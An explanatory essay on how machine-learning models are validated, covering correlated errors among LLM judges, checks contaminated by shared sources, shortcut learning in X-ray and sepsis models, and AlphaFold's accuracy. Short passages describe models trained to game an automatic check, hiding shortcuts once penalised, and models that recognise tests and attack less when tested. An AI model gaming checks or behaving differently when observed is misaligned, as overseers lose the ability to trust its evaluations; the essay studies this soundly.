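The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. One in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong, compared with about one in 10,000 if the judges had been independent. Unanimity was still informative, because it was about four times as common when the panel was right as when it was wrong. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about.

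Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. On one set of 400 pairs, three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

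Errors overlapped much less between these leading models and smaller, openly available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%. The small models added independence but also made many more mistakes, so a user who wants the best verdict can't choose judges by independence alone.

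A company's name is therefore a poor guide to independence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead measured how many patterns two models' answers share. They tested how well a compression program could shorten the answers together, and corrected for how often each character appeared. Among 38 models, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the pairs with the most. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared errors in this way. The association between shared patterns and shared errors was modest, and nobody has yet shown that choosing a checker by this measure catches more mistakes.

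A second model may still help if it looks for mistakes instead of voting. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that one model had written. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not verify some of the records of the original model's reviews, which makes the comparison less reliable.

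Even a checker whose errors are unrelated to a model's may do worse as the model improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes an experiment in which only the model varied, and stronger models' mistakes were subtler and harder for the same checker to catch. A false acceptance rate measured on an old model's mistakes may therefore underestimate the rate for its successor.

### References that share the model's sources

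A check can also lose its independence through the reference data. Suppose some values in a solubility database come from a formula, and the developers trained the model on values from the same formula. If the formula is wrong for large molecules, the model's predictions for them will match the database and both will be wrong. The match would show only that the model had learned the formula. Weather records can have the same problem because they are partly the output of models.

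Kim, Garg and colleagues measured what happens when one language model's answers serve as the reference for grading others. Models less accurate than the reference scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as right answers. This inflation was especially strong for models from the same company as the reference. Models more accurate than the reference scored too low, because they lost marks whenever they were right and the reference was wrong.

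The reference can also contain the same evidence that the model received. *GeoArbiter* (Li, 2026) measured the effect with three models that describe satellite images. An image may show a large building without showing whether it is a school, and models often guess. Li's system looks up the image's coordinates in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and gives the model records of nearby places' names and uses. It withholds records of things that the image can show, such as runways.

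Each model described 3,000 images with and without the records. Another language model, the judge, split the descriptions into separate claims and compared each with a reference. Li counted a claim as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference. When the reference included the map records, adding records to the models' input reduced the hallucination rate by 19% to 45%, depending on the model. When Li removed all the map records except the place's category from the reference, the reduction was 10% to 26%.

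So about half of the apparent improvement depended on giving the judge the same records as the model. If a record gives a school the wrong name and the model copies it, a judge with that record will count the claim as supported. But the lower figures aren't necessarily accurate, because a judge given only the category cannot confirm a correct name and may reject some good claims. When two people reviewed a sample, they found that about 40% of the claims the judge had marked as contradicted were not contradicted.

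Other evidence suggests that part of the improvement was real. Li also asked the models to choose each place's main use from four options and checked their choices against recorded answers that did not come from the map. The selected records raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points. Li had avoided captions and questions derived from OpenStreetMap because they would have made the test circular.

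### Checks used as training targets

A check can start out independent of a model and stop being so when developers train the model to pass it. Training strengthens whatever makes outputs pass. This is often correctness, but it can also be any feature that lets wrong outputs pass.

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and an automatic check passes 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The developers then train the model to pass the check. It still answers 700 correctly, but it has learned a style that gets 80% of its wrong answers accepted:

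| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 30 | 240 |
| Share of all answers that pass | 70% | 91% |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 96% | 73% |

Developers who watched only the pass rate would see a large improvement, although the model is no more accurate and a pass has lost most of its value as evidence. The check has not changed, but training has moved the model's errors to the cases where the check is also wrong.

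The same can happen to checks on how a model works. Google's October 2026 report on its model Gemini 4 Argon describes a case where penalising openly discussed shortcuts did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

Developers can protect themselves by keeping a second check out of training and using it only to evaluate the trained model. The second check has to accept different wrong answers from the first, or a style that gets wrong answers past one will get them past both. If developers keep choosing between models by their scores on the second check, it gradually becomes a target too, like a reused test set.

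Some checks remain more reliable than others when a model is trained to pass them. A proof checker accepts almost no invalid proofs, so training a model to pass it mostly rewards valid ones. The model can still be rewarded for proving an easier statement than the one people intended, because the checker doesn't compare the two.

### Trusting the check

People usually judge whether a check is reliable by comparing its results with accepted ones. But if the accepted results came from similar checks, it is unclear how anyone knows that those results are right.

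The sociologist Harry Collins called a version of this problem the experimenter's regress. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. They needed to know whether there were waves of that strength to detect before they could decide which detectors worked, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins argued that experiments alone could not break the circle and that the physicists' judgements of one another's competence helped end the dispute.

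The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration can break it. Physicists can send a pulse of known energy into a detector and see whether the detector registers it, without assuming anything about whether gravitational waves are arriving. Weber's critics did this and found that their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than Weber's. Bovens and Hartmann also list calibration against more reliable instruments among the ways to get stronger evidence from a doubtful instrument.

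Collins answered that calibration assumes the pulses affect the detector much as real waves would. This assumption does limit what calibration shows, but it does not make the reasoning circular again, because it concerns how a detector responds to energy, which physicists can investigate separately from whether the waves exist.

Calibrating a check on a model means running the check on outputs that people already know to be right or wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. This again assumes that the examples resemble the outputs the check will later judge, and that assumption needs scrutiny. Planted errors like Song's are easy to produce in large numbers, but a checker that finds them may miss the mistakes a model makes on its own.

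Using the model's real mistakes avoids this problem but takes more work as models improve. By the rule of three, testers who want to show that a checker accepts fewer than 10% of a model's errors need about 30 known errors, and the checker must reject all of them. If the model errs once in 100 answers, testers will have to determine whether each of about 3,000 answers is correct to find 30 errors.

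## Right answers for the wrong reasons, and failure under new conditions

Even a check that never errs compares only a model's answers with the evidence. A model can pass by using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the tested cases, and then fail in cases where the two no longer occur together. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The word "Posting" was a shortcut for the program that used it to recognise messages about atheism.

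### A shortcut in chest X-rays

In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held out from training, but the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, cites this case and mentions one difference between the collections, the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. A network could use any such difference to get the right answer without using the part of the image that shows the lungs.

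Oh and Jin describe how the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to find out what the networks were using. Some maps highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that identify the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. On X-rays from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

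The held-out test could not reveal the shortcut because its images came from the same two collections as the training images. The shortcut showed up in external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from another place, time or population. This method detects only shortcuts that fail in at least one of the populations tested. Oh and Jin suggest that patients' positioning for an X-ray may correlate with the diagnosis in every available dataset, so external validation could miss a model's reliance on it.

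Suppose a hospital always positions sick patients differently from healthy ones when it X-rays them, and that one model responds to signs of disease while another responds to positioning. The two models give the same answer for every patient, so testing them on more of these patients can't show which one the hospital has. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but the data contains no such patient. Researchers would have to create the case by altering an image, or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. Either way, they need to know something about the disease or the hospital that the test scores can't tell them.

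### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes the training data make a shortcut unavoidable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks around suspicious lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks, perhaps using information that the photographs did not show. The most accurate model for those photographs would therefore have used the ink too, and every well-trained model would share the fault.

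D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers who select models only by that score get an arbitrary one of these. That model may use the features they intended or a shortcut.

To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test may compare subgroups, use data from a different instrument, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test differed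 on the stress tests, so the training data had not forced the same shortcut on all of them. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to get a model that behaves well elsewhere without giving up ordinary accuracy, but they have to test for the behaviour they want.

Later research treats this as an established problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines it in medical imaging, where papers often claim that a new model beats an old one. An earlier analysis had found that in 86% of papers on image classification, the probability that such a claim was false exceeded 5%. That analysis did not account for differences between training runs of the same model. Once these are included, researchers need stronger evidence to show that one model is better.

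A shortcut can also raise a model's average score. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared text classifiers trained in the ordinary way with classifiers trained by invariant risk minimisation, which is meant to make a model rely on features that predict the answer equally well in several settings. The tests included an irrelevant cue that either agreed with the right label or contradicted it.

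| Test texts | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Clean | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The ordinary model has the higher simple average, 73.4% against 70.4%, although it depends much more on the cue. If every text contained the cue, the ordinary model would remain more accurate until the cue contradicted the label in about 60% of texts. Users who are sure that their cases will resemble the training data may therefore reasonably prefer it, but those who expect conditions to change have to accept somewhat lower accuracy at first to be protected when they do.

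*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for two small models that answer questions about images. As the researchers trained them on more kinds of misleading images, the models got better at kinds they had not seen but worse at ordinary images. This suggests that some of their earlier success on ordinary images came from shortcuts. It also conflicts somewhat with D'Amour and colleagues' hope that models can behave well under new conditions without getting worse on ordinary data, though the two studies used different methods.

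### The Epic sepsis model

A medical model can also use doctors' own suspicions as a shortcut. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

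Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the curve of 0.63. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, Wong and colleagues found that:

- the model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67%
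- it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total
- about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis
- in 183 cases, the alert was for a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics

Alerts were therefore about 1.9 times as common in stays with sepsis as in stays without it, which is a low likelihood ratio for a warning that doctors are supposed to act on. Only about one alert in 38 was for a patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

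Epic calculated its figures correctly, but its definition of sepsis depended on what clinicians did. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The developers had in effect built and tested a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. A hospital that wants to catch the cases clinicians miss needs a different test, because this one doesn't show whether the model can find them.

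*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model's success depended on what doctors had already done. Across 77,582 stays at the same university's medical centre, the area under the curve was 0.87 for all predictions made until the patient went home. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for those made before any sign that doctors were testing or treating for it.

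The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score and trigger a sepsis warning. The warning might be correct, but the doctor would learn nothing from it. Part of the drop may instead be due to the model having less information about a patient early in a stay. Epic also disputed the broader criticism. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a spokesperson said that other organisations using the model in different ways had published evidence of benefits to patients.

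In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had trained the new version locally. The new version was better at every site, and it lost little accuracy when the analysis included only predictions made before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local training at three hospitals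 in the Boston area.

| Study | Version | Predictions counted | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | Before sepsis | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before signs of testing or treatment | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Before sepsis, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | Before sepsis, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 |
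| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | Before signs of clinicians' recognition | 0.80–0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Before sepsis, by three definitions | 0.85–0.94 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Before the first lactate test, one definition | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Highest score per patient | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Each prediction separately | 0.62 |

Epic's own figure for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, agrees much better with the outside tests. The problem of clinicians' suspicion seems smaller but remains. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and in Dutta and colleagues' study the score fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first such order. It did not fall for predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics under the same definition of sepsis.

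A hospital still cannot rely on a single figure from the 2026 results. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The new version did better where more cases began in the emergency department, and worse in large specialist hospitals with more complicated patients. Its alerts were live during the study and may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Because the study's definition of sepsis included both, the diagnoses used to check the model may not have been fully independent of it. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

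Tuttle and colleagues obtained areas under the curve of both 0.86 and 0.62 from the same patients. The usual method takes one score per patient and ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found about 24 false alarms for every true one. Silencing further alarms for eight hours after each one, as some hospitals do, lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

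### From a reliable model to a claim about the world

Scientists often want to know what an accurate model responds to, partly because they hope to learn how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue that accuracy and a good explanation of the model are not enough for this. They write the reasoning as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. In the X-ray case, f is the true relation between chest images and infection, h* is the trained network and g* is the saliency map. People can check two links:

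- **Reliability** compares the model's predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes (h* with f).
- **Faithfulness** compares the explanation with the model (g* with h*).

Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon works. The saliency maps correctly showed that the networks used the side markers, and they showed the use of cloudy areas in the lungs in the same way. The researchers could tell which feature was a shortcut only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

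Oh and Jin argue that the problem remains even with a perfect model and a perfect explanation. Suppose someone adds one stone to a pile on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. One program predicts the size of the pile by adding up the days. Another calculates n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of days. Both are always right, and a programmer can explain each perfectly, but only the explanation of the first program describes how the pile grew. A scientist who had only the second program could see it pass every test, have a perfect explanation of it, and still hold a false belief about how the pile grew.

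Scientists could instead build what they know about the phenomenon into the model, so that the model has to work the same way. Oh and Jin accept that this can succeed, but point out that the knowledge then comes from the scientists, not from the test record or the explanation. It also covers only the level of detail the scientists specified.

Oh and Jin distinguish two readings of the chain. The strong reading, which they reject, is that it shows how the phenomenon actually works. The weak reading is that it gives a possible account, which scientists can then investigate. Even the weak reading requires some outside support, such as an existing theory or a way to test the idea, because otherwise the explanation only describes a program.

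The weak reading draws heavily on Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?*, which compares machine learning models to the highly simplified models that scientists have long used. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling represented a city as a checkerboard on which people move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Even mild preferences for similar neighbours produced segregation. The model leaves out moving costs and institutional racism, which exist in real cities, but it still shows one way segregation could arise.

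Sullivan argues that a model can represent something without resembling it, if people know how to translate facts about the model into claims about the world. A photograph with inverted colours looks less like its subject than an ordinary photograph does, but someone who knows the colours are inverted can learn just as much from it. A melanoma classifier that works on shrunken images and arrays of numbers can be useful in the same way. For many models, however, nobody knows the right translation. Sullivan therefore agrees with Oh and Jin that scientists need evidence from outside the model before they treat a possible explanation as the actual one.

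None of this counts against believing a prediction, since both programs are always right about the size of the pile.

### Whether trust requires knowledge

Vandenburgh argues that a high success rate is not enough to justify trusting even a model's predictions. On this account, trusting a model means accepting its output as true without further inquiry, which is appropriate only if the user can know that the output is true. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it is 8:14 forms a true belief, and a justified one if they have no reason to think the clock has stopped. They still do not know the time, because they are right by luck.

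Statistics alone can also fail to give knowledge. Suppose one company runs 80% of a city's buses and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company is probably responsible, but most people would not want a court to hold it liable on that basis. Vandenburgh thinks some accurate models provide this kind of evidence. One example is a program that calls every patient healthy when only 2% have the disease, which makes it right 98% of the time.

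According to Vandenburgh, the missing condition is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, so judging safety means considering situations slightly different from the real one. Suppose a model distinguishes gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the picture. It may be right about nearly every photograph, but if it would also call a warbler in front of water a gull, even its correct answers about gulls are unsafe.

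Whether a model's diagnoses are safe depends on where people use it. A model that mistakes SARS for Covid-19 may give safe diagnoses where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid-19 diagnoses would be unsafe, since each could easily have been wrong. But Vandenburgh does not require a model to withstand every possible trick. A determined enough adversary can fool people too, and they still know things in ordinary circumstances.

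Defenders of computational reliabilism can agree with Vandenburgh about the SARS case, because the model's success rate in that hospital would be low. But if gulls appear near water almost everywhere that people will use the bird model, a reliabilist would accept its next answer and Vandenburgh would not.

The reliabilist has the better case if trust means willingness to act, because people can sensibly act without knowledge when little is at stake. But the user of the bird model needs a reason to think the link between gulls and water will continue to hold, and a high score on past photographs is a weak reason. The safety condition helps users identify which untested cases to worry about.

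### Whether validation makes inspection unnecessary

The dispute matters in medicine because hospitals have to decide whether to use models that nobody can follow. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that evidence of reliability can justify a doctor's belief in such a model's output. The philosopher Alex John London took a similar position in 2019. Aspirin is one precedent, since doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. By contrast, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow.

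Durán and Jongsma object that making an algorithm transparent only moves the problem. If a second program explains how an opaque program classifies moles, users need a reason to believe the explanation, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. Using a third program to explain the second would leave them with the same problem.

This argument is weaker than it appears. It applies to explanations that people add to an opaque model, but not to a short scoring rule that a doctor can work through by hand, which is closer to what Rudin recommends. Explanations of opaque models can also be checked externally. In the study of X-ray networks, swapping the side markers showed that the markers affected the output, so the researchers did not have to rely on the saliency maps alone.

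Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable output justifies a belief about the patient, but they acknowledge that the doctor needs more to justify a treatment, including deliberation about what is desirable for the patient.

The Epic model supports parts of both positions. Its first version used logistic regression, which is fairly simple, and failed badly at Michigan. The second version, a more complex combination of decision trees, did better at all four health systems that ran both. A simple type of model therefore doesn't guarantee good performance, and outside tests were necessary to show which version was better. But the first version's list of inputs included antibiotics, which gave anyone who saw it a reason to test how the model did before treatment began, as Kamran and colleagues eventually did.

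The main thing inspection can add to a model's good record is a warning about where that record may not carry over, but the warning can be false. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, also 0 or 1. The model calculates x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if the result is above 0.5. When both numbers are 1, an explanation would correctly show that y affected the calculation, but y never changes the answer, and the model is always right.

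There is little recent evidence that such warnings help. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes Hinns and colleagues' method of comparing the explanations of several models produced by the same training procedure. If equally accurate models rely on different features, the data do not determine which features matter. Developers can make this comparison before they have any data from a new hospital, but they cannot use it to tell which model will fail there.

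*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) looked inside networks more directly, using probes, which are simple models that estimate a particular quantity from a network's internal numbers. When the researchers changed the kind of data, the networks' prediction errors became 12 to 15 times as large. The probes also did worse, and in one network the share of a quantity's variation that the probe could recover dropped from 64% to 40%.

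The researchers point out that a probe's reading can fall either because the network represents the quantity less well or because the new data contain less information about it. Much of the rise in error came from the data, because the new cases were harder to predict by any method. But the networks' errors were also 2.1 to 2.6 times the lowest achievable on the new data, whereas they had been almost exactly the lowest achievable on the old data. The readings fell only when the probes were run on the new data, so the result does not show that inspecting the networks beforehand would have predicted the failure.

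For now, inspection is most useful for choosing stress tests. If a saliency map highlights a side marker, researchers can swap the marker. The test takes little effort, and if the model's answer changes, they have found a shortcut. A hospital that cannot inspect its model can still run external validations, but it has to guess which conditions to vary.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, ordinary use is itself a new condition, and even a large random sample of test results may reveal little about how the model behaves there. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported on replays of a test in which a model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that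 they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be a response to the test, and the rate of attacks in ordinary use could be higher than the replays suggest. To measure that rate, testers need records of ordinary use or tests that the model cannot distinguish from it.

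## Scientific predictions compared with physical measurement

Scientists can often use a model without knowing how it will behave under new conditions, because they plan to test its answer. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, explains this with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people look for ideas worth pursuing, and the context of justification, where they give reasons for believing a claim. Duede argues that a model's opacity matters mainly when scientists treat its output as a finding. If they use the output only to decide what to investigate, the reasons for belief come from the later proof or experiment, wherever the idea came from.

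### Models that suggest ideas

In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to an algebraic property called its signature, but they had no definite conjecture. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection. Next they measured how much each geometric property contributed to the network's accuracy, and three stood out. They used these three to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network had been right only 40% of the time.

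In Duede's other case, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow large earthquakes, with an area under the curve of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory rests on its own predictions and its fit with established physics. That is right, but the theory is less fully separated from the network than the knot result is, because no proof is available. To test the theory independently, geophysicists need data from earthquakes that were not used to find the three quantities.

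Scientists can rely on Duede's distinction only if the later test could have contradicted the model's prediction. If they use the model's output to interpret the measurement, some of the justification comes from the model. How much they do this varies widely between sciences.

### Protein structure

Duede mentions protein folding as a case where scientists treat a network's outputs as findings. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and its function depends on the shape the chain folds into. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the order of the residues. Its developers have published predictions for about 200 million proteins, far more than anyone could measure.

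Researchers usually measure a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and calculate a density map, which shows where the electrons are. They then fit a model of the atoms to the map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

An electron density map is only partly measured, because the detector records the strength of the scattered X-rays but not their phase, which is also needed to calculate the map. Crystallographers often reconstruct the phase from a similar structure, and *AlphaFold two years on* reports that many now use an AlphaFold prediction for this.

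In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 AlphaFold predictions with density maps calculated from the original X-ray data. They used AlphaFold predictions, but not the deposited models, to help calculate the maps, so any remaining influence of the starting structure should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models nevertheless fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Because the maps were made with AlphaFold's help, this disagreement is more convincing than close agreement would have been.

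AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. Terwilliger and colleagues measured, in ångströms (Å), how far the predicted positions were from those in the deposited structures. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

| Confidence score | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
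| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold's confidence score is informative, but even among residues that its developers call very high confidence, one in ten was badly misplaced. Proteins' natural flexibility may explain some of this. When researchers crystallised the same protein in two different arrangements, the measured structures differed by more than 2 Å at 5% of residues.

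Smaller errors matter to chemists who design drugs, because a drug touches the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain. Terwilliger and colleagues attached each predicted side chain to the measured main chain, so that errors elsewhere would not count against it. About 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the density map, compared with only 2% for pairs of measured structures. Predictions were no better for residues that biologists had singled out in their papers, where 53 of 733 conflicted with the maps.

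The sample was also easy for AlphaFold. In the sample, 86% of residues scored above 90. Across all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90, and 42% score below 70. If the table's error rates held for all human proteins, about 42% of residues would be off by more than 2 Å, compared with 13% in the sample. This estimate is only illustrative, because many low-scoring regions are disordered and have no single shape to predict.

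Testing more crystals would not necessarily solve this problem. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* reports a search for measured structures of regions where the prediction had a low score but looked like normal protein. Of 551 such predictions, only 35 had a measured structure that covered much of the region. Proteins that are easy to measure tend to be the ones AlphaFold predicts with confidence, so the archive has few structures for testing its other predictions.

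Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses, which returns them to Duede's context of discovery. Researchers do not always follow this advice. *Extending structural surfaceomics to identify aberrant conformations of tumor surface proteins* used crosslinking, in which a chemical joins two parts of a protein that are close together. The joined parts were close enough in AlphaFold's structure in 1,446 cases and too far apart in 217. The researchers interpreted most of the 217 as evidence that cancer had changed the protein's shape, partly because AlphaFold's confidence was high at 158 of them.

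That is weak support, because the score estimates local accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues found confident predictions with whole sections of a protein in the wrong position relative to each other. Two residues can therefore both have high scores while the predicted distance between them is wrong. Some of the 217 may well be real changes, but the researchers would need the healthy protein's measured shape to show this.

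### Newer versions and single mutations

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, still makes errors, ranging from one slightly misplaced oxygen atom to loops tens of ångströms from where experiments found them, according to *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2025). A 2026 review, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, cites evidence that in some cases the model gives a definite shape to 22% of residues that have none.

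Predicting the effect of changing one residue is a harder test for the program. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) collected measured structures for 6,967 pairs of proteins, each consisting of a normal protein and a version with one mutation. Each normal protein had at least five separate X-ray structures, which showed how much its measured shape varied without any mutation. They divided the change caused by the mutation by this variation. For many mutations the ratio was close to 1, meaning the mutation had no detectable effect on shape.

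A program that ignored mutations would therefore do well on most of these proteins, and only the larger changes severely test a program's predictions. The correlation between predicted and measured change at the mutated residue was about 0.55 across all pairs, but about 0.2 among mutations that caused large changes. Correlations often fall when the range is restricted, but that does not seem to fully explain this drop. The change in how much of the protein's surface is exposed to water had a correlation of about 0.6 with the measured change in shape, and this did not fall for large changes. However, nobody can use that quantity to predict the new shape, because calculating it requires knowing the new shape.

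Liu and colleagues also checked whether AlphaFold 3 had benefited from having the answers in its training data. They repeated the analysis on 181 mutants from after the training cutoff and got similar results.

### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs also predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together (co-folding), which is what drug designers most want to know. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cites a standard test in which AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of molecules within 2 Å of their measured position. A program could reach this accuracy by modelling the forces between atoms, or by recognising the type of protein and placing the molecule where molecules usually sit in it.

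Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to separate the two by changing the binding site, the pocket where the molecule sits. They started with a human protein called CDK2 and ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven residues of CDK2 have side chains that touch ATP. Masters and colleagues changed all eleven in three ways and asked four co-folding programs to predict the result:

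- They replaced the residues with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so that the pocket lost most of its grip on ATP.
- They replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so that the pocket was full.
- They replaced each one with a residue of very different size and polarity.

All four programs still put ATP in the emptied pocket. Two left it entirely inside the filled pocket, and the other two moved it only partly out. Some predictions had atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes with the same three changes. After each change, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

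Masters and colleagues relied on chemical reasoning and on simulations of the forces between atoms. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the results are not a comparison with measurement. In the simulations, ATP was bound 61% of the time in normal CDK2, 42% in the emptied pocket and never in the other two altered proteins. The emptied pocket is a poor test because ATP may really stay there. The other two are much better evidence that the programs were reproducing a memorized position.

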